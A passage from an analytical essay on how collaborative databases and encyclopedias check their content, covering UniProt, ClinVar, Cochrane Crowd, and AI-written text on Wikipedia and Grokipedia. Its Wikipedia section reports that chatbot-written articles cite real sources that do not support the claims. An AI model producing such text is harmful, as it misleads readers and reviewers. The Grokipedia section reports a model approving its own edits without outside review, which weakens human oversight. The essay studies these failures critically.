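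Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder (2026) traced the result in *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome*. About 126 million entries last appeared in 2025, and UniProt had marked another 59 million for removal by January 2026, leaving 141 million. The sequences remain in an archive, but people who use only the main search will not find them, and the archive lacks most of the annotation. Of all the entries the researchers traced, UniProt kept 62.5% of those from animals, plants and other eukaryotes, but only 22.6% of those from archaea, a group of microbes that includes many little-known species.

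Some of this loss is harmless, since nobody browsing a protein database needs tens of thousands of nearly identical HIV proteins. But the records listed for removal included one for BCR-ABL1, a fused protein that drives some leukaemias and is an important drug target. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder do not know how common such cases are.

### ClinVar's stars

ClinVar began in 2013 and belongs to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). When a laboratory finds a variant in a patient's gene, it has to decide whether the variant explains the illness. It normally chooses one of five classifications: pathogenic, likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign or benign. Two laboratories may classify the same variant differently, and they wouldn't have known this before they shared their results. ClinVar publishes their classifications side by side, along with others from researchers, clinics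 and patient registries.

ClinVar gives each variant up to four gold stars for the level of review behind its classification. It does not check whether the classification is right or change it.

| Stars | Who supports the classification |
|---|---|
| Four | A group that issues practice guidelines |
| Three | A recognised expert panel |
| Two | Several submitters who gave their criteria and agree |
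| One | One submitter who gave criteria, or several who disagree |
| None | Submitters who gave no criteria, or no classification |

To earn a star in ClinVar, submitters must also provide their evidence or a public contact. A verdict from a panel or guideline group determines the rating of the whole record, even if some laboratories disagree. Those laboratories' submissions stay visible, and ClinVar still accepts new ones. Citizendium, by contrast, hid later corrections to an approved page in a separate draft.

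This open intake has let ClinVar grow quickly. Technology Networks' *Celebrating One Million Records* reports that it received its millionth submission in December 2019. By spring 2026, ClinVar had 6.8 million submissions from 3,332 submitters, covering 4.5 million variants. These totals imply that at least 48% of the variants have only one submission, since otherwise there would be more submissions in total. Most of these single-submission variants can therefore have at most one star.

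Few variants have three stars. The paper *The Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen)* reports that panels organised by ClinGen, an NIH-funded programme, had classified 5,161 variants by January 2024, about 0.1% of the variants now in ClinVar. Some other recognised groups have also contributed, but even three times as many variants would be only about 0.3%.

The stars let users set their own standard for which records to trust. A cancer-testing service described in *ClinVar Database Evolution and Impact on Potential Pathogenic Germline Variant Reporting* treated a variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic only if at least two submitters or an expert panel had classified it that way. In 24 genes, the number of variants that met this standard rose by 43% between March 2022 and March 2024, so the service could use ClinVar's growth without trusting every new record.

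ClinVar gives the same single star to a variant with one submission and to a variant on which laboratories disagree, so users have to read the wording next to the star to tell them apart. Agreement between two laboratories may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because laboratories consult ClinVar when they classify variants and the second may have followed the first. Labels on AI outputs could carry a similar mark to show whether one person, several people or an expert had checked them. The mark should also show whether the second person saw the first one's answer.

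### Expert panels and what they change

A group that wants to award three stars has to apply to ClinGen for recognition, declare its members' financial interests and describe how it handles conflicts. If a gene already has a panel, ClinVar asks specialists in that gene to consider joining it. The new panel then adapts the general guidelines for classifying variants to its own gene or disease and tests the new rules on a pilot set. The US Food and Drug Administration has recognised this process, which it describes as also including training and the re-evaluation of old classifications.

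Setting up a panel is evidently slow. ClinGen began in 2013, and by April 2026 only 40 of its 76 panels for classifying variants had full approval (Riggs 2026, *The Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen)*). Some of the other 36 may have started recently, so we can't tell from these totals how long a typical panel takes.

In *Development of RS1-specific ACMG/AMP variant classification criteria with pilot variant curation*, a panel of specialists in inherited eye disease classified 54 variants of the gene RS1. ClinVar already had 47 of them, and the panel's classifications changed 21 of those records.

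| Change to the ClinVar record | Variants |
|---|---|
| Moved between neighbouring levels of confidence, such as pathogenic and likely pathogenic | 7 |
| Settled a mixed label, such as "pathogenic/likely pathogenic" | 5 |
| Gained a first classification | 4 |
| Moved from likely pathogenic or likely benign to uncertain | 3 |
| Resolved a disagreement between submitters | 2 |

This 45% rate of change overstates how often the earlier submitters were wrong. Twelve of the changes adjusted only the label's confidence level, and the panel did not move any variant between pathogenic and benign. In three cases, the panel withdrew a judgment that it thought the evidence did not support. The panel also chose variants to represent every classification and every part of the gene, so the rate may not hold for RS1 as a whole, and it is even less certain for other genes.

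ClinGen depends on many people's time. Riggs counts 2,820 members in 76 countries. Since 2018 the programme has also recruited volunteers from outside its panels. Roughly 3,700 people have expressed interest, and more than 2,500 of them have completed training. Many stay beyond the six months ClinGen asks for. These results are encouraging evidence of how well ClinGen recruits, but they don't include how many hours its members work or how many of them leave.

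### Conflicts between submitters

ClinVar counts a conflict when submitters disagree about whether a variant is on the pathogenic side, on the benign side or uncertain. *Major Causes of Conflicting Interpretations of Variant Pathogenicity in Rare Disease* explains that since 2018 ClinVar has ignored smaller differences, such as benign versus likely benign. Changes in the conflict rate around that date may therefore reflect the new definition.

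*ClinGen Curation of ClinVar* counts more than 28,000 variants that some submitters consider pathogenic or likely pathogenic and others do not. This is only about 0.6% of ClinVar's variants, but submitters can't disagree about a variant unless it has more than one submission. Among variants that do, the rate must be at least 1.2%.

The figure is much higher in some genes when less serious conflicts are included. In December 2025, *The Spectrum of Genetic Causes of Familial Hypercholesterolemia Phenotype* examined three genes that affect cholesterol and found conflicts for 1,236 of 10,810 variants, or 11%. The rate ranged from 7% in one gene to 17% in APOB. Submitters had also wrongly linked more than 60% of the APOB variants to both high and low cholesterol. A star rating would not reveal this mistake if all the submitters made it.

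The panels classified an average of about 500 variants a year in ClinGen's first decade. At that rate, resolving 28,000 conflicts would take more than 50 years, though the panels are probably faster now that more of them have approval. But many of the conflicts arise because a submission is out of date or inaccurate. ClinGen has started a separate project to review these, and ClinGen's *Review Status* lists a "flagged submission" label that carries no stars. Finding one obsolete submission should take far less expert time than classifying the variant from scratch.

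*ClinVar and HGMD genomic variant classification accuracy has improved over time* gives an example of how these submissions linger. In April 2014, a catalogue of genetic diseases listed a variant of the gene ASS1 as pathogenic without giving criteria. By December 2020, six other submissions classified it as benign or likely benign and one as uncertain, but the original was still there. The study nevertheless found that ClinVar became more accurate over time, as measured by how much disease the database's labels would imply. Open submission can therefore improve a collection even when early mistakes remain in it, provided that people can see the later evidence next to them.

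### Who pays, and who chooses what to check

UniProt's curators are paid for this work, largely with public money, and Orchard and Hermjakob say such posts are hard to fund. Poux and colleagues (2017) cite a survey that put the benefits of biological databases at more than 20 times their running cost, but it assessed a whole institute, not Swiss-Prot alone. ClinVar gets most of its first-round judgments without paying for them, because laboratories have to classify variants for their own patients anyway. ClinGen, which organises the panels, is supported by NIH grants that run only through 2026. The panels also rely on specialists and volunteers whose main work is elsewhere.

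Swiss-Prot's curators choose which proteins and papers to work on. They favour new functions, new structures and links to disease, and they admit they lack the resources to cover organisms with small research communities. Submitters decide what enters ClinVar, and a panel reviews a gene only if enough specialists organise to study it. Both methods send experts where they are likely to be useful, but neither gives an unbiased estimate of how often the unreviewed records are wrong. That would require checking a random sample of those records, including ones for proteins and genes that no specialist has chosen to study.

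## Cochrane Crowd: trained volunteers with experts for the disagreements

Swiss-Prot's curators need years of training because a single paper can raise several difficult questions. Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews the evidence on medical treatments, found one question in its work that most volunteers can learn to answer quickly, which is whether a paper reports a randomised controlled trial. These trials assign patients to treatments by chance, and about 90% of Cochrane's reviews accept nothing else. But a database search broad enough to catch nearly all of them can return 20 other papers for each trial, which somebody has to discard.

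Volunteers have done much of this work since 2014, and since 2016 on a website called Cochrane Crowd. They read a paper's title and abstract to decide whether it describes a randomised trial. The trials go into a central register that all of Cochrane's reviewers can search, so one decision can serve many reviews.

### Training, agreement and adjudication

Anyone can join with a name and an email address. *Crowdsourcing in health evidence synthesis* (Noel-Storr, 2022), a thesis by the researcher who leads the project, reports that newcomers first work through about 20 practice records but do not have to pass a test to do the main task. Other tasks have stricter entry rules. For four COVID-19 reviews, Noel-Storr, Gartlehner and colleagues required volunteers to score at least 80% on 16 practice records (*Crowdsourcing the identification of studies for COVID-19-related Cochrane Rapid Reviews*,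 2022).

Each volunteer then labels real records "trial", "reject" or "unsure" without seeing anyone else's answers. Four identical answers in a row settle a record. If anybody disagrees or is unsure, the record goes to adjudication, where a resolver, a highly experienced volunteer, makes the final decision.

Volunteers who have judged 1,000 records with at least 90% accuracy on both trials and non-trials become "experts". Their answers count double, so two of them are enough to settle a record. These volunteers earn their authority by doing the task well, unlike Citizendium's editors, whose authority came from outside the project.

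### Accuracy on the main task

Noel-Storr compared the crowd's decisions with those of two experienced specialists and a third who settled their disagreements. Sensitivity is the share of real trials that the crowd recognised, and specificity is the share of other records that it rejected.

| Source of records | Records | Trials recognised | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sent to resolvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
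| Journal and conference papers | 6,041 | 457 of 461 | 99.1% | 99.0% | 16.6% |
| The US trial registry | 11,040 | 5,596 of 5,613 | 99.7% | 98.6% | 19.7% |
| The World Health Organization's registry portal | 5,000 | 1,012 of 1,036 | 97.7% | 99.4% | 14.9% |

The thesis gives the last specificity as 99.1%, but its own counts work out at 99.4%.

These are excellent results, though the people who built the system also evaluated it. The crowd accepted 515 papers as trials, but 58 of them, or 11%, were something else. Trials made up only 8% of the papers, so a 1% error rate among all the others produced a lot of false alarms. Noel-Storr, one of the evaluators, is therefore too generous in writing that only about one in a hundred records sent to the register is wrongly labelled as a trial.

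This does Cochrane little harm, because reviewers look at a paper again before using it. It would matter more to a team searching AI outputs for rare failures. If 1% of outputs were harmful and the team's reviewers had 99% sensitivity and specificity, half of the outputs they flagged would be harmless.

### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose three people judge a record, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right on 0.9³ = 72.9% of records and all three are wrong on 0.1³ = 0.1%. They therefore agree on 73% of records, and 0.14% of their unanimous answers are wrong. The other 27% of records go to an expert. Adding a fourth judge reduces the error rate among unanimous answers to about 0.015%, but raises the expert's share to 34%.

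An accuracy of 90% is realistic for individuals. In a randomised trial that used the Cochrane Crowd website, people screening abstracts alone missed 13% of relevant studies (Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues, *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*).

The assumption of independence is harder to defend. Suppose that 5% of records contain a misleading phrase, and that each judge has a 90% chance of getting each such record wrong. On the remaining records, the judges make independent errors and are right 94.2% of the time, which keeps their overall accuracy at 90%.

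| | Independent errors | Shared misconception |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each judge | 90% | 90% |
| Records on which all three agree | 73% | 83% |
| Records sent to an expert | 27% | 17% |
| Unanimous answers that are wrong | 0.14% | 4.4% |

The misconception makes the judges' unanimous answers wrong about 32 times as often. It also makes the system look better, because the judges agree more and need the expert less. Adding a fourth judge hardly helps, since 4.2% of the unanimous answers would still be wrong.

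Cochrane's volunteers seem to share some misconceptions. Several of the 58 papers they wrongly accepted described people whom researchers had "randomly selected" for a study, which is different from randomly assigning them to treatments. The crowd missed four trials, three of which it rejected unanimously, so those three never reached a resolver. If four independent volunteers had judged each of the 461 trials, and each volunteer missed 10% of them, we would expect only about 0.05 unanimous rejections. But pairs of experts could also reject a record, which makes chance agreement on a wrong answer more likely, so three cases do not prove that the errors were shared.

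One of the missed trials suggests how volunteers can make the same error even when they cannot see one another's answers. The website highlights more than 80 words and phrases that help people recognise a study's design. In this trial's abstract, the researchers reported using a "random number table", a phrase that was not yet on the list, so nobody who read it got the usual hint.

Resolvers cannot catch these mistakes, because they see only the records on which volunteers disagree or are unsure. An expert also needs to check a random sample of the unanimous answers. In the example above, checking 100 such answers would reveal about four mistakes. Specialists similarly classified every record in the sample for Cochrane's evaluation, and the organisers then revised the guidance on random selection.

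### Harder questions and fallible resolvers

The crowd has had more trouble judging whether a study is relevant to a particular review. In *Crowdsourcing citation-screening in a mixed-studies systematic review* (Noel-Storr, Redmond and colleagues, 2021), 78 volunteers screened 9,546 records for a review of how to train staff to monitor babies' heart rates during labour. The review team eventually included 50 studies. At least one volunteer had marked each of them as potentially relevant or unsure, but the only resolver rejected eight, which reduced sensitivity to 84%.

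The researchers repeated the task with 85 new volunteers and two resolvers, and kept a disputed record unless both resolvers rejected it. The volunteers unanimously rejected two of the 50 studies and the resolvers lost no others, so sensitivity was 96%. The resolvers made about 2.6 times as many decisions as before. That is a lot of extra work for a team with few experts, but a single resolver can undo the benefit of having several people look at each item.

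In the first round, the crowd finished in 33 hours, while the review team took 410. But the crowd used more than twice as much human time, spread over many more people. Volunteers spent about six seconds on each judgment, compared with about four for the team, and most records needed three volunteers but only two team members.

The four COVID-19 reviews produced more disagreement. The crowd missed four of 109 relevant studies but correctly rejected only 71% to 89% of the irrelevant records, and 8% to 29% of records needed adjudication. More recently, *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, a review that its team updates as new studies appear, reported that the crowd found 109 of 123 eligible studies, or 89%. The reviewers blamed a complicated question and a training module with only five practice records.

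All these comparisons treat the review team's final list as correct, so they cannot detect studies the team missed. Still, they show that 99% accuracy on one question does not guarantee the same accuracy on another. Cochrane therefore tested the crowd as a whole before relying on it for a project on preventing dengue. The volunteers had to find more than 97% of the relevant studies in 2,000 records that the project's authors had already screened, and they found 99% (Noel-Storr, 2026, *Cochrane Crowd*).

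### Who does the work

More than 39,000 people had joined Cochrane Crowd by January 2026, compared with about 950 in March 2015, when Noel-Storr, Dooley and colleagues described the early version in *The Embase project 2*. By 2022 volunteers had made over eight million judgments on more than two million records. In the 2026 figures, 46% of volunteers have a postgraduate education and 41% are students in a health-related field, so they are not typical members of the public, though 24% are completely new to health research.

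Far fewer people are active than have signed up. Cochrane's *Geographic Group 4* (2026), an activity report, lists a total of 1,814 for Cochrane Crowd. This is probably the number of people who took part over a year, which would be less than 5% of those who ever joined. Cochrane's *Volunteering Strategy 2025-2028* (2025) aims to keep volunteers for longer but does not say how long they stay now. The accuracy studies provide little evidence about attrition because they do not follow individual volunteers over time.

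The work can also be divided very unevenly among volunteers. In one of the COVID-19 reviews, the busiest volunteer assessed 3,168 of the 4,378 records, while another assessed ten. Cochrane can replace an ordinary volunteer fairly easily, since a newcomer needs only brief training. Resolvers are harder to replace because it takes much longer to become one.

### The classifier in front of the crowd

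The volunteers' answers also trained a program that now screens most records before people see them. Thomas, McDonald and colleagues trained it on 280,620 records that the crowd had labelled (*Machine learning reduced workload with minimal risk of missing studies*, 2021). The program learned which words and short phrases distinguish trials from other papers, and uses them to score each new record.

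Cochrane required the program to keep at least 99% of trials. The researchers set the cut-off score using 49,025 older records that specialists had classified by reading the full papers. At that cut-off, the program discarded 58% of the records. About one in 12 of the records it kept was a trial, so the volunteers still had to reject most of them.

Thomas and colleagues then tested the program on 44,007 studies from existing Cochrane reviews. It kept 99.5% and missed 224, most of them older. This result excludes records with very short or missing abstracts, which go directly to people. With those records included, the program would have kept 93.8%. Moberg and Gornitzki (2025), researchers at a Swedish government agency, later tested the program on 1,103 trials in *Combining search filters for randomized controlled trials with the Cochrane RCT Classifier*, and it kept 99.64%.

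In 2018 the program removed 41% of records (185,039 of 449,480) from the volunteers' workload. By 2020 it was processing about 244,000 records a year for the main task, while volunteers assessed roughly 106,000, about as many as in 2014. Together they handled six times as many records as Cochrane's small specialist team had in 2010. If the program keeps 99.5% of trials and the crowd recognises 99.1% of those, the two stages miss about 1.4% of trials.

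Noel-Storr warns that automation may also have made the task less accessible to beginners, because the program removes many of the easy cases. A program trained on the crowd's labels can also learn the crowd's misconceptions. Thomas and colleagues reduced this risk by using records that other people had classified to set the cut-off and test the program.

Since 2019, review authors have been able to send their own search results through a similar process called Screen4Me. It removes records that Cochrane has already classified as non-trials, applies the program and passes what is left to the crowd. By January 2026 more than 200 reviews had used it, which reduced their authors' screening work by an average of 72%.

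The program is not a language model, but Cochrane is bringing other forms of AI into its work. In one newer task, volunteers see a machine's suggestions while they identify a study's patients, treatments and outcomes. The suggestions may save time, but several volunteers could accept the same wrong one, much as one laboratory may follow another in ClinVar. Cochrane has also selected AI tools for a study of screening and data extraction. It chose them based on information their developers supplied, so their selection is not evidence that they work well.

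Other researchers have applied the agreement rule to language models, accepting a decision when three models agree and sending the rest to people. The same arithmetic applies as with volunteers, and models trained on similar text may well share misconceptions, so they could agree on a wrong decision that no person would review.

### Judgments that suit a crowd

Noel-Storr (2019), in *Working with a new kind of team*, points out that this approach works only for questions with a right and a wrong answer. A narrow question also helps. Deciding whether a study belongs in a review involves its patients, treatments and outcomes as well as its design. Cochrane separated out the question about design, which volunteers can usually answer from the abstract.

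The training takes little effort per paper because the same 20 practice records prepare people for hundreds of thousands of papers. By contrast, each COVID-19 review needed its own training module, which took staff three to five hours to create, and one of those reviews had only 948 records. Many mistakes also do little harm, since a wrongly accepted paper takes up a little of a reviewer's time, and reviewers may find a missed trial through another paper's references.

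Some checks on AI outputs, such as whether a cited paper exists or whether a summary includes the dose of a drug, have these features. Whether medical advice suits a particular patient is a much broader question, and the answer may depend on facts missing from the output. Experts often disagree about such judgments, so a resolver's verdict may be one more opinion. A mathematical argument is either valid or not, but 20 examples will not teach most people to tell which.

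Reviewers can sometimes divide a broad judgment into narrow ones, as Cochrane did, but someone still has to judge whether the whole is correct. Medical advice can cite real papers and give the correct dose, yet recommend the wrong treatment.

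## AI-written encyclopedia articles on Wikipedia and Grokipedia

Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, a person who knows nothing about a subject has been able to produce a plausible encyclopedia article on it in minutes. Checking that article against its sources still takes much longer.

Three encyclopedias have different policies on using AI. The English Wikipedia now forbids most AI-written text. The Korean Wikipedia lets editors translate articles with a language model but limits how often each editor can use it. Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, uses a language model to write the articles and to accept or reject corrections.

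### More drafts on the English Wikipedia

The volunteers at Articles for Creation, who review newcomers' drafts, have complained about AI. *Artificial intelligence in Wikimedia projects*, Wikipedia's article on the subject, quotes a reviewer who was "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts". The figures are less dramatic. Samwalton9-WMF, a Wikimedia Foundation employee, collected them in *How has the reviewer workload at English Wikipedia's Articles for Creation process...* (2025), a discussion on the developers' task tracker.

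| Year | Drafts accepted | Drafts deleted | Accepted, as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12,752 | 131,854 | 8.8% |
| 2022 | 10,408 | 119,702 | 8.0% |
| 2023 | 12,377 | 113,947 | 9.8% |
| 2024 | 12,209 | 104,986 | 10.4% |

In the two years after ChatGPT's release, deletions fell and the acceptance rate rose slightly, so these figures show no sign of a surge in AI drafts.

In 2025, up to October, people made about 23% more draft submissions per month than in earlier years, although the number was falling again by then. Part of the increase came from repeat submissions. The number of different drafts rose by only about 13%, and each draft was submitted about 9% more often on average.

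A rise of 23% can be serious for a team with little slack. In the simple queueing model described earlier, reviewers who were using 80% of their capacity would be using 98%, and the average wait would be more than 12 times as long. Wikipedia's reviewers avoided this by completing about 25% more reviews a month. Regular backlog figures stopped in June 2024, when Wikipedia disabled the software that displayed them. An organised drive brought the backlog below 500 in early June 2025, but it then began to grow again, as it had after earlier drives.

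Nobody in the discussion estimated what share of the drafts AI had written. A colleague's initial analysis was "inconclusive". Samwalton9-WMF had expected the acceptance rate to fall if chatbots were causing the increase, but it hardly moved. This is some evidence against a flood of worthless drafts, but the data have two gaps that would hide AI drafts in particular. They leave out drafts that administrators deleted without a formal review, which often happens to obvious AI text. They also miss many drafts that people submitted by pasting in code instead of using the standard form, and chatbots may tell people to do this.

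In the same data, the acceptance rate rose from about 16% to 31% during a drive in November 2023. Reviewers explained that during drives they are more enthusiastic about long or complicated articles, including good ones that have been waiting for a while. In ordinary months, then, extra weak drafts may keep reviewers away from good but difficult ones, leaving those to wait longest.

### From quick deletion to a ban

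Deleting a Wikipedia article usually requires a week-long discussion. In August 2025, the English Wikipedia let administrators skip this discussion for two kinds of AI-written article, according to Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles*. One kind contains phrases that a chatbot addressed to its user, such as an announcement that the requested article follows. The other cites papers that do not exist or are irrelevant, such as beetle research in an article on computer science. heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* reports that the editors who wrote the rule reasoned that a leftover chatbot phrase shows the submitter had not even proofread the article.

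Both signs are easy to check and hard to dispute, but anyone can remove the first by deleting the chatbot's greeting. In November 2025 the community went further and adopted a guideline whose only rule was that people should not use language models to generate new articles from scratch. *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*, a page by Wikipedia volunteers who deal with AI-written text, calls the guideline intentionally "very spartan". It did not cover text added to existing articles. In March 2026 the community extended the ban to chatbot text anywhere in an article, except for AI-assisted translation and minor copyediting.

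Checking an edit takes longer than generating one, so enforcing a ban by examining each edit would bring back the original problem. According to Wikipedia's page on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, once the community determines that somebody has a history of using AI, any editor may revert a series of that person's changes without reviewing each one. Articles that the person wrote almost alone can go through a special deletion process. Anyone who wants to restore the text has to check that the sources are reliable and support it, and rewrite it where necessary.

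Presumptive removal applies one judgment about an editor to many of their edits, much as UniProt applies one rule to many proteins. It makes rejecting AI text almost as easy as producing it, and leaves the slow work of checking to whoever thinks the text is worth saving. However, it will also remove some accurate work, and a mistaken finding that somebody used AI could lead others to remove everything that person has written. Halfaker and colleagues' findings about rejected newcomers suggest that some people would then leave, though nobody seems to have measured this yet.

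### Real sources that do not support the text

The best evidence about what is wrong with AI-written articles comes from Wiki Education, a charity that teaches university students and others to edit Wikipedia. It brings in about 19% of the English edition's new active editors. In 2025 its staff used an AI detector called Pangram to check 3,078 articles created in its programmes since 2022. The detector flagged 178, all created after ChatGPT's release. About half of the staff then spent a month comparing the flagged articles with their sources.

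Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) reports that only 7% of the flagged articles had invented references, the problem Wiki Education had expected to find. More than two-thirds of the articles failed because they cited real, relevant sources for plausible information that the sources did not contain. In most of the flagged articles, this was true of nearly every sentence with a citation.

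Volunteers can easily check whether a source exists, but here that check would have found only about a dozen of the roughly 120 bad articles. The rule on fabricated citations would also have missed most of them, because their sources were real. Wiki Education says that most of the edits it eventually reverted had looked acceptable at first glance. Many of Wikipedia's reviewers look for vandalism and a tidy list of references, and would probably have let these edits through.

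The staff probably spent far longer repairing the articles than the authors had spent on them. They moved recent work back to private drafts, cut some articles down to a few reliable sentences, and proposed deleting others. In several cases, other Wikipedia editors objected and cancelled the proposal, even though the staff had found the content entirely unsupported.

The staff did not publish a failure rate for the 2,900 articles that Pangram had not flagged, and students also misreport sources without using AI. If just one in 20 of those articles failed the same test, there would be 145 more bad articles, more than the staff found among the flagged ones. Checking a random sample of a few hundred unflagged articles would have shown whether Pangram was finding most of the unsupported text or only the part that chatbots wrote.

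In the second half of 2025, Wiki Education ran participants' edits through the detector almost as soon as they made them and emailed anyone whose work the detector flagged. Based on the earlier trend, it had expected about 25% of participants to add AI text to live articles, but the detector flagged only 5% for doing so. The warnings probably helped, since most concerned early exercises and reached people before they edited an article. But there was no comparison group, and because Wiki Education used the same detector to trigger the warnings and measure their effect, participants who learned to disguise AI text would also have lowered the share flagged.

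Wiki Education's July 2026 update, *Generative AI and Wikipedia*, is more cautious about what a detector can do. Pangram seems to raise few false alarms on ordinary prose. When researchers gave it student edits from 2015 up to ChatGPT's release, it classified them all as human-written. It was less reliable on bibliographies and outlines, so Wiki Education switched off the warnings for those exercises. But the charity admits it has no good way to measure how much AI text the detector misses.

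Wiki Education therefore treats a flag as a reason to look more closely, not as proof. Staff remove the flagged text from the live article and ask its author to quote the passage behind each claim. If the author can do this, the text may return, whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. This triage is sensible because it moves much of the work from the staff to the author, and a reviewer can compare a sentence with a quoted paragraph much faster than with a whole book. It also avoids arguments over whether a student used a chatbot, which neither side can easily settle. Some instructors discovered how bad the citations were only when they tried to defend work that their students swore they had written themselves.

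### WikiVault and the Korean translation queue

The Korean Wikipedia had more reason to want help from AI. One of its long-standing editors estimates that it has a tenth as many articles as the English edition but only about 2.5% as many active contributors, so each contributor has about four times as many articles to look after. Editors had long relied on translation to fill gaps because relatively few sources are in Korean, but existing tools handled Wikipedia's links, citations and formatting badly.

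One editor therefore built WikiVault with funding from Wikimedia Korea, the local Wikimedia association. It uses a language model to translate an English article, converts the links and templates to their Korean equivalents, and shows both versions side by side so the editor can correct the translation and publish it. Its designers expected trouble with cleanup, so editors had to turn the tool on in their settings, they saw a notice to review every translation, and each edit carried a public tag.

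*When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) used those tags to measure what happened between May 2025 and February 2026.

| | With WikiVault | Share of Korean Wikipedia's total |
|---|---|---|
| Editors | 55 | 0.1% |
| Edits | 9,566 | 0.6% |
| New articles | 7,607 | 11.1% |
| Text added | 220 million bytes | 27.0% |

The average WikiVault edit added about 23,000 bytes of text, compared with about 400 for other edits, so counting edits would have shown almost no change in the workload.

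Nearly 80% of the tool's users had made more than 1,000 edits before they first tried it, so most of them knew the rules. They still differed in how carefully they checked their translations. One newcomer compared the English article, WikiVault's version and a second machine translation. A veteran of more than ten years usually published straight away and added the translation to a personal list to look at later.

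Articles created with WikiVault were longer than comparable articles, but there was no sign that other people checked them more. Song and colleagues matched 4,360 WikiVault articles with articles on similar topics that editors had created in the same week without the tool. The WikiVault articles were 68% longer at first and still 65% longer 12 weeks later. They were slightly less likely to be edited in the week after they were created, and about as likely after that. When editors used WikiVault to expand an existing article, it did attract extra edits, but only for about three weeks.

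Users repeatedly complained about the backlog on the community's main discussion page. One administrator counted 3,366 articles in the category for unreviewed translations. Some may not have come from WikiVault, but the total equals more than four months of the tool's output. Editors created a separate category for WikiVault's articles and formed a team to review them, but the backlog persisted. One user who valued the tool feared that somebody would propose banning AI, and suggested a daily limit on translations instead. After discussion, the community introduced a limit for each user on 23 February 2026.

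The study's data end on the same day, so we don't know whether the limit worked. Song and colleagues did not check whether the translations were accurate. One of the researchers belongs to Wikimedia Korea, which paid for the tool, though the paper discusses the problems openly.

The translated articles may contain fewer unsupported statements than Wiki Education found, because people had already chosen the sources and written the text for the English article. The English Wikipedia's ban makes an exception for translation. But a translator can copy a mistake into a second language, where fewer people may notice it. Several editors told the researchers that they generally trusted the English article's references, and one explained that sources held in libraries were often hard to get from Korea. WikiVault also imported English editors' decisions about what matters. An administrator complained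 that some colleagues had started to treat the English edition's style as the correct one, and other editors worried that their encyclopedia would come to mirror it.

WikiVault may also stop people from acquiring a skill it depends on. Experienced editors can tell when a translation breaks a local rule because they have spent years writing and translating by hand. If newcomers start with the tool, it is unclear how future reviewers will learn this. However, one newcomer said that without the tool he might have given up while trying to learn Wikipedia's formatting.

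### Grokipedia's automated gate

Grokipedia opened with about 885,000 articles written by Grok, xAI's language model, and by August 2026 it claimed more than six million. Readers cannot edit the articles, but they can highlight a passage and suggest a change, which Grok approves or rejects, usually with a written reason. DiResta and Robertson (2026) report in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* that in the first few months the median suggestion received a decision in about three minutes. Each article has a public log of suggestions and their outcomes.

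On Grokipedia, a model reviews content before publication, without human reviewers. This looked like a solution to the queues that formed at Nupedia and Articles for Creation, because xAI can add reviewing capacity by running more copies of the model.

*Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), a Tow Center for Digital Journalism analysis published in the Columbia Journalism Review, found that Grok's own suggestions for edits to Grokipedia had risen sharply in December 2025 and now made up more than three-quarters of the total. Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions, compared with 70% of those from people. In one case, it suggested updating a politician's entry to include her quarrel with a television host, then rejected the idea because it would distract from more notable events.

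Grok rejects a third of its own proposals, so it does not simply approve everything it suggests. But the acceptance rate doesn't measure whether its decisions were right, and neither CJR nor anyone else seems to have compared them with experts' verdicts. Grok also writes the articles it reviews, so the writer and the reviewer share the same misconceptions. If Grok has learned something false, it may write the error into an article, fail to suggest a correction and reject a correction from a reader.

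### How outsiders noticed the halt

Grok stopped reviewing suggested edits around 24 April 2026, without an announcement from xAI. While looking at submitted suggestions, DiResta and Robertson noticed that some had gone unreviewed for more than six weeks. They first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive topics, so they submitted an indisputable fact, that SpaceX had gone public in June. Their suggestion also went unreviewed, as did earlier ones from other people proposing the same update.

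To find out how widespread the problem was, the researchers searched Grokipedia for each of the 10,000 most common title words and collected the most-viewed articles it returned, because the site has no ranking of its articles. Of these, 34,519 articles had received at least one suggestion, for a total of 225,496 suggestions. None of the articles had a decision from the past three months. On the article about ChatGPT, Grok had approved 12 suggestions on 24 April, the day people made them, and had not answered any since.

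The articles might still have been changing even though the log was frozen, so DiResta and Robertson compared copies of about 480 articles from before and after the halt, using the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The text had not changed in any of them. Together, these checks make a very strong case that the whole system had stopped, and they required no cooperation from xAI.

Grok's own suggestions had stopped in stages between March and mid-April, which suggests a decision or fault inside the company rather than an overload. Readers kept submitting about 216 suggestions a week, and 13,002 were waiting by August. At that rate, only about 3,000 of them would have arrived after reviewing stopped, so many of the others may already have been waiting by then.

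The log was also unreliable. A rewrite of the whole encyclopedia in March removed many of the passages that readers had highlighted, and the software then relabelled accepted suggestions as rejected. The Tow Center had recorded ten approved suggestions for the article on the actress Prunella Scales. Nine now appeared as rejected, though the article seemed to include the changes. An auditor who relied on the current log would therefore underestimate how often Grok had accepted people's suggestions.

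A few very committed contributors lost the most. Thirteen users had made 42.6% of all human suggestions, and one of them had submitted more than 8,000. One frequent contributor wrote that someone he believed to be an xAI employee had acknowledged his complaint but could not tell him more. In late September, Grok began to recheck some articles and process suggestions again, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026), a Turkish news report.

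### How good the articles are

Grokipedia took much of its material from Wikipedia. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) summarises earlier studies, which found that Grokipedia's articles were much longer than Wikipedia's and had poorer citations, especially on political and controversial subjects. Two studies found that both encyclopedias mostly framed political subjects in a left-leaning way, with Grokipedia modestly to the right of Wikipedia. All this work examined Grokipedia's first version. The second is much less wordy, so the results may be out of date.

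*Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) also found that Grok was more likely to rewrite a Wikipedia article if it had many references and if editors often changed it and reverted one another. Rewriting was most likely to cause arguments on these articles, where human editors had done the most to settle disagreements about wording and sources.

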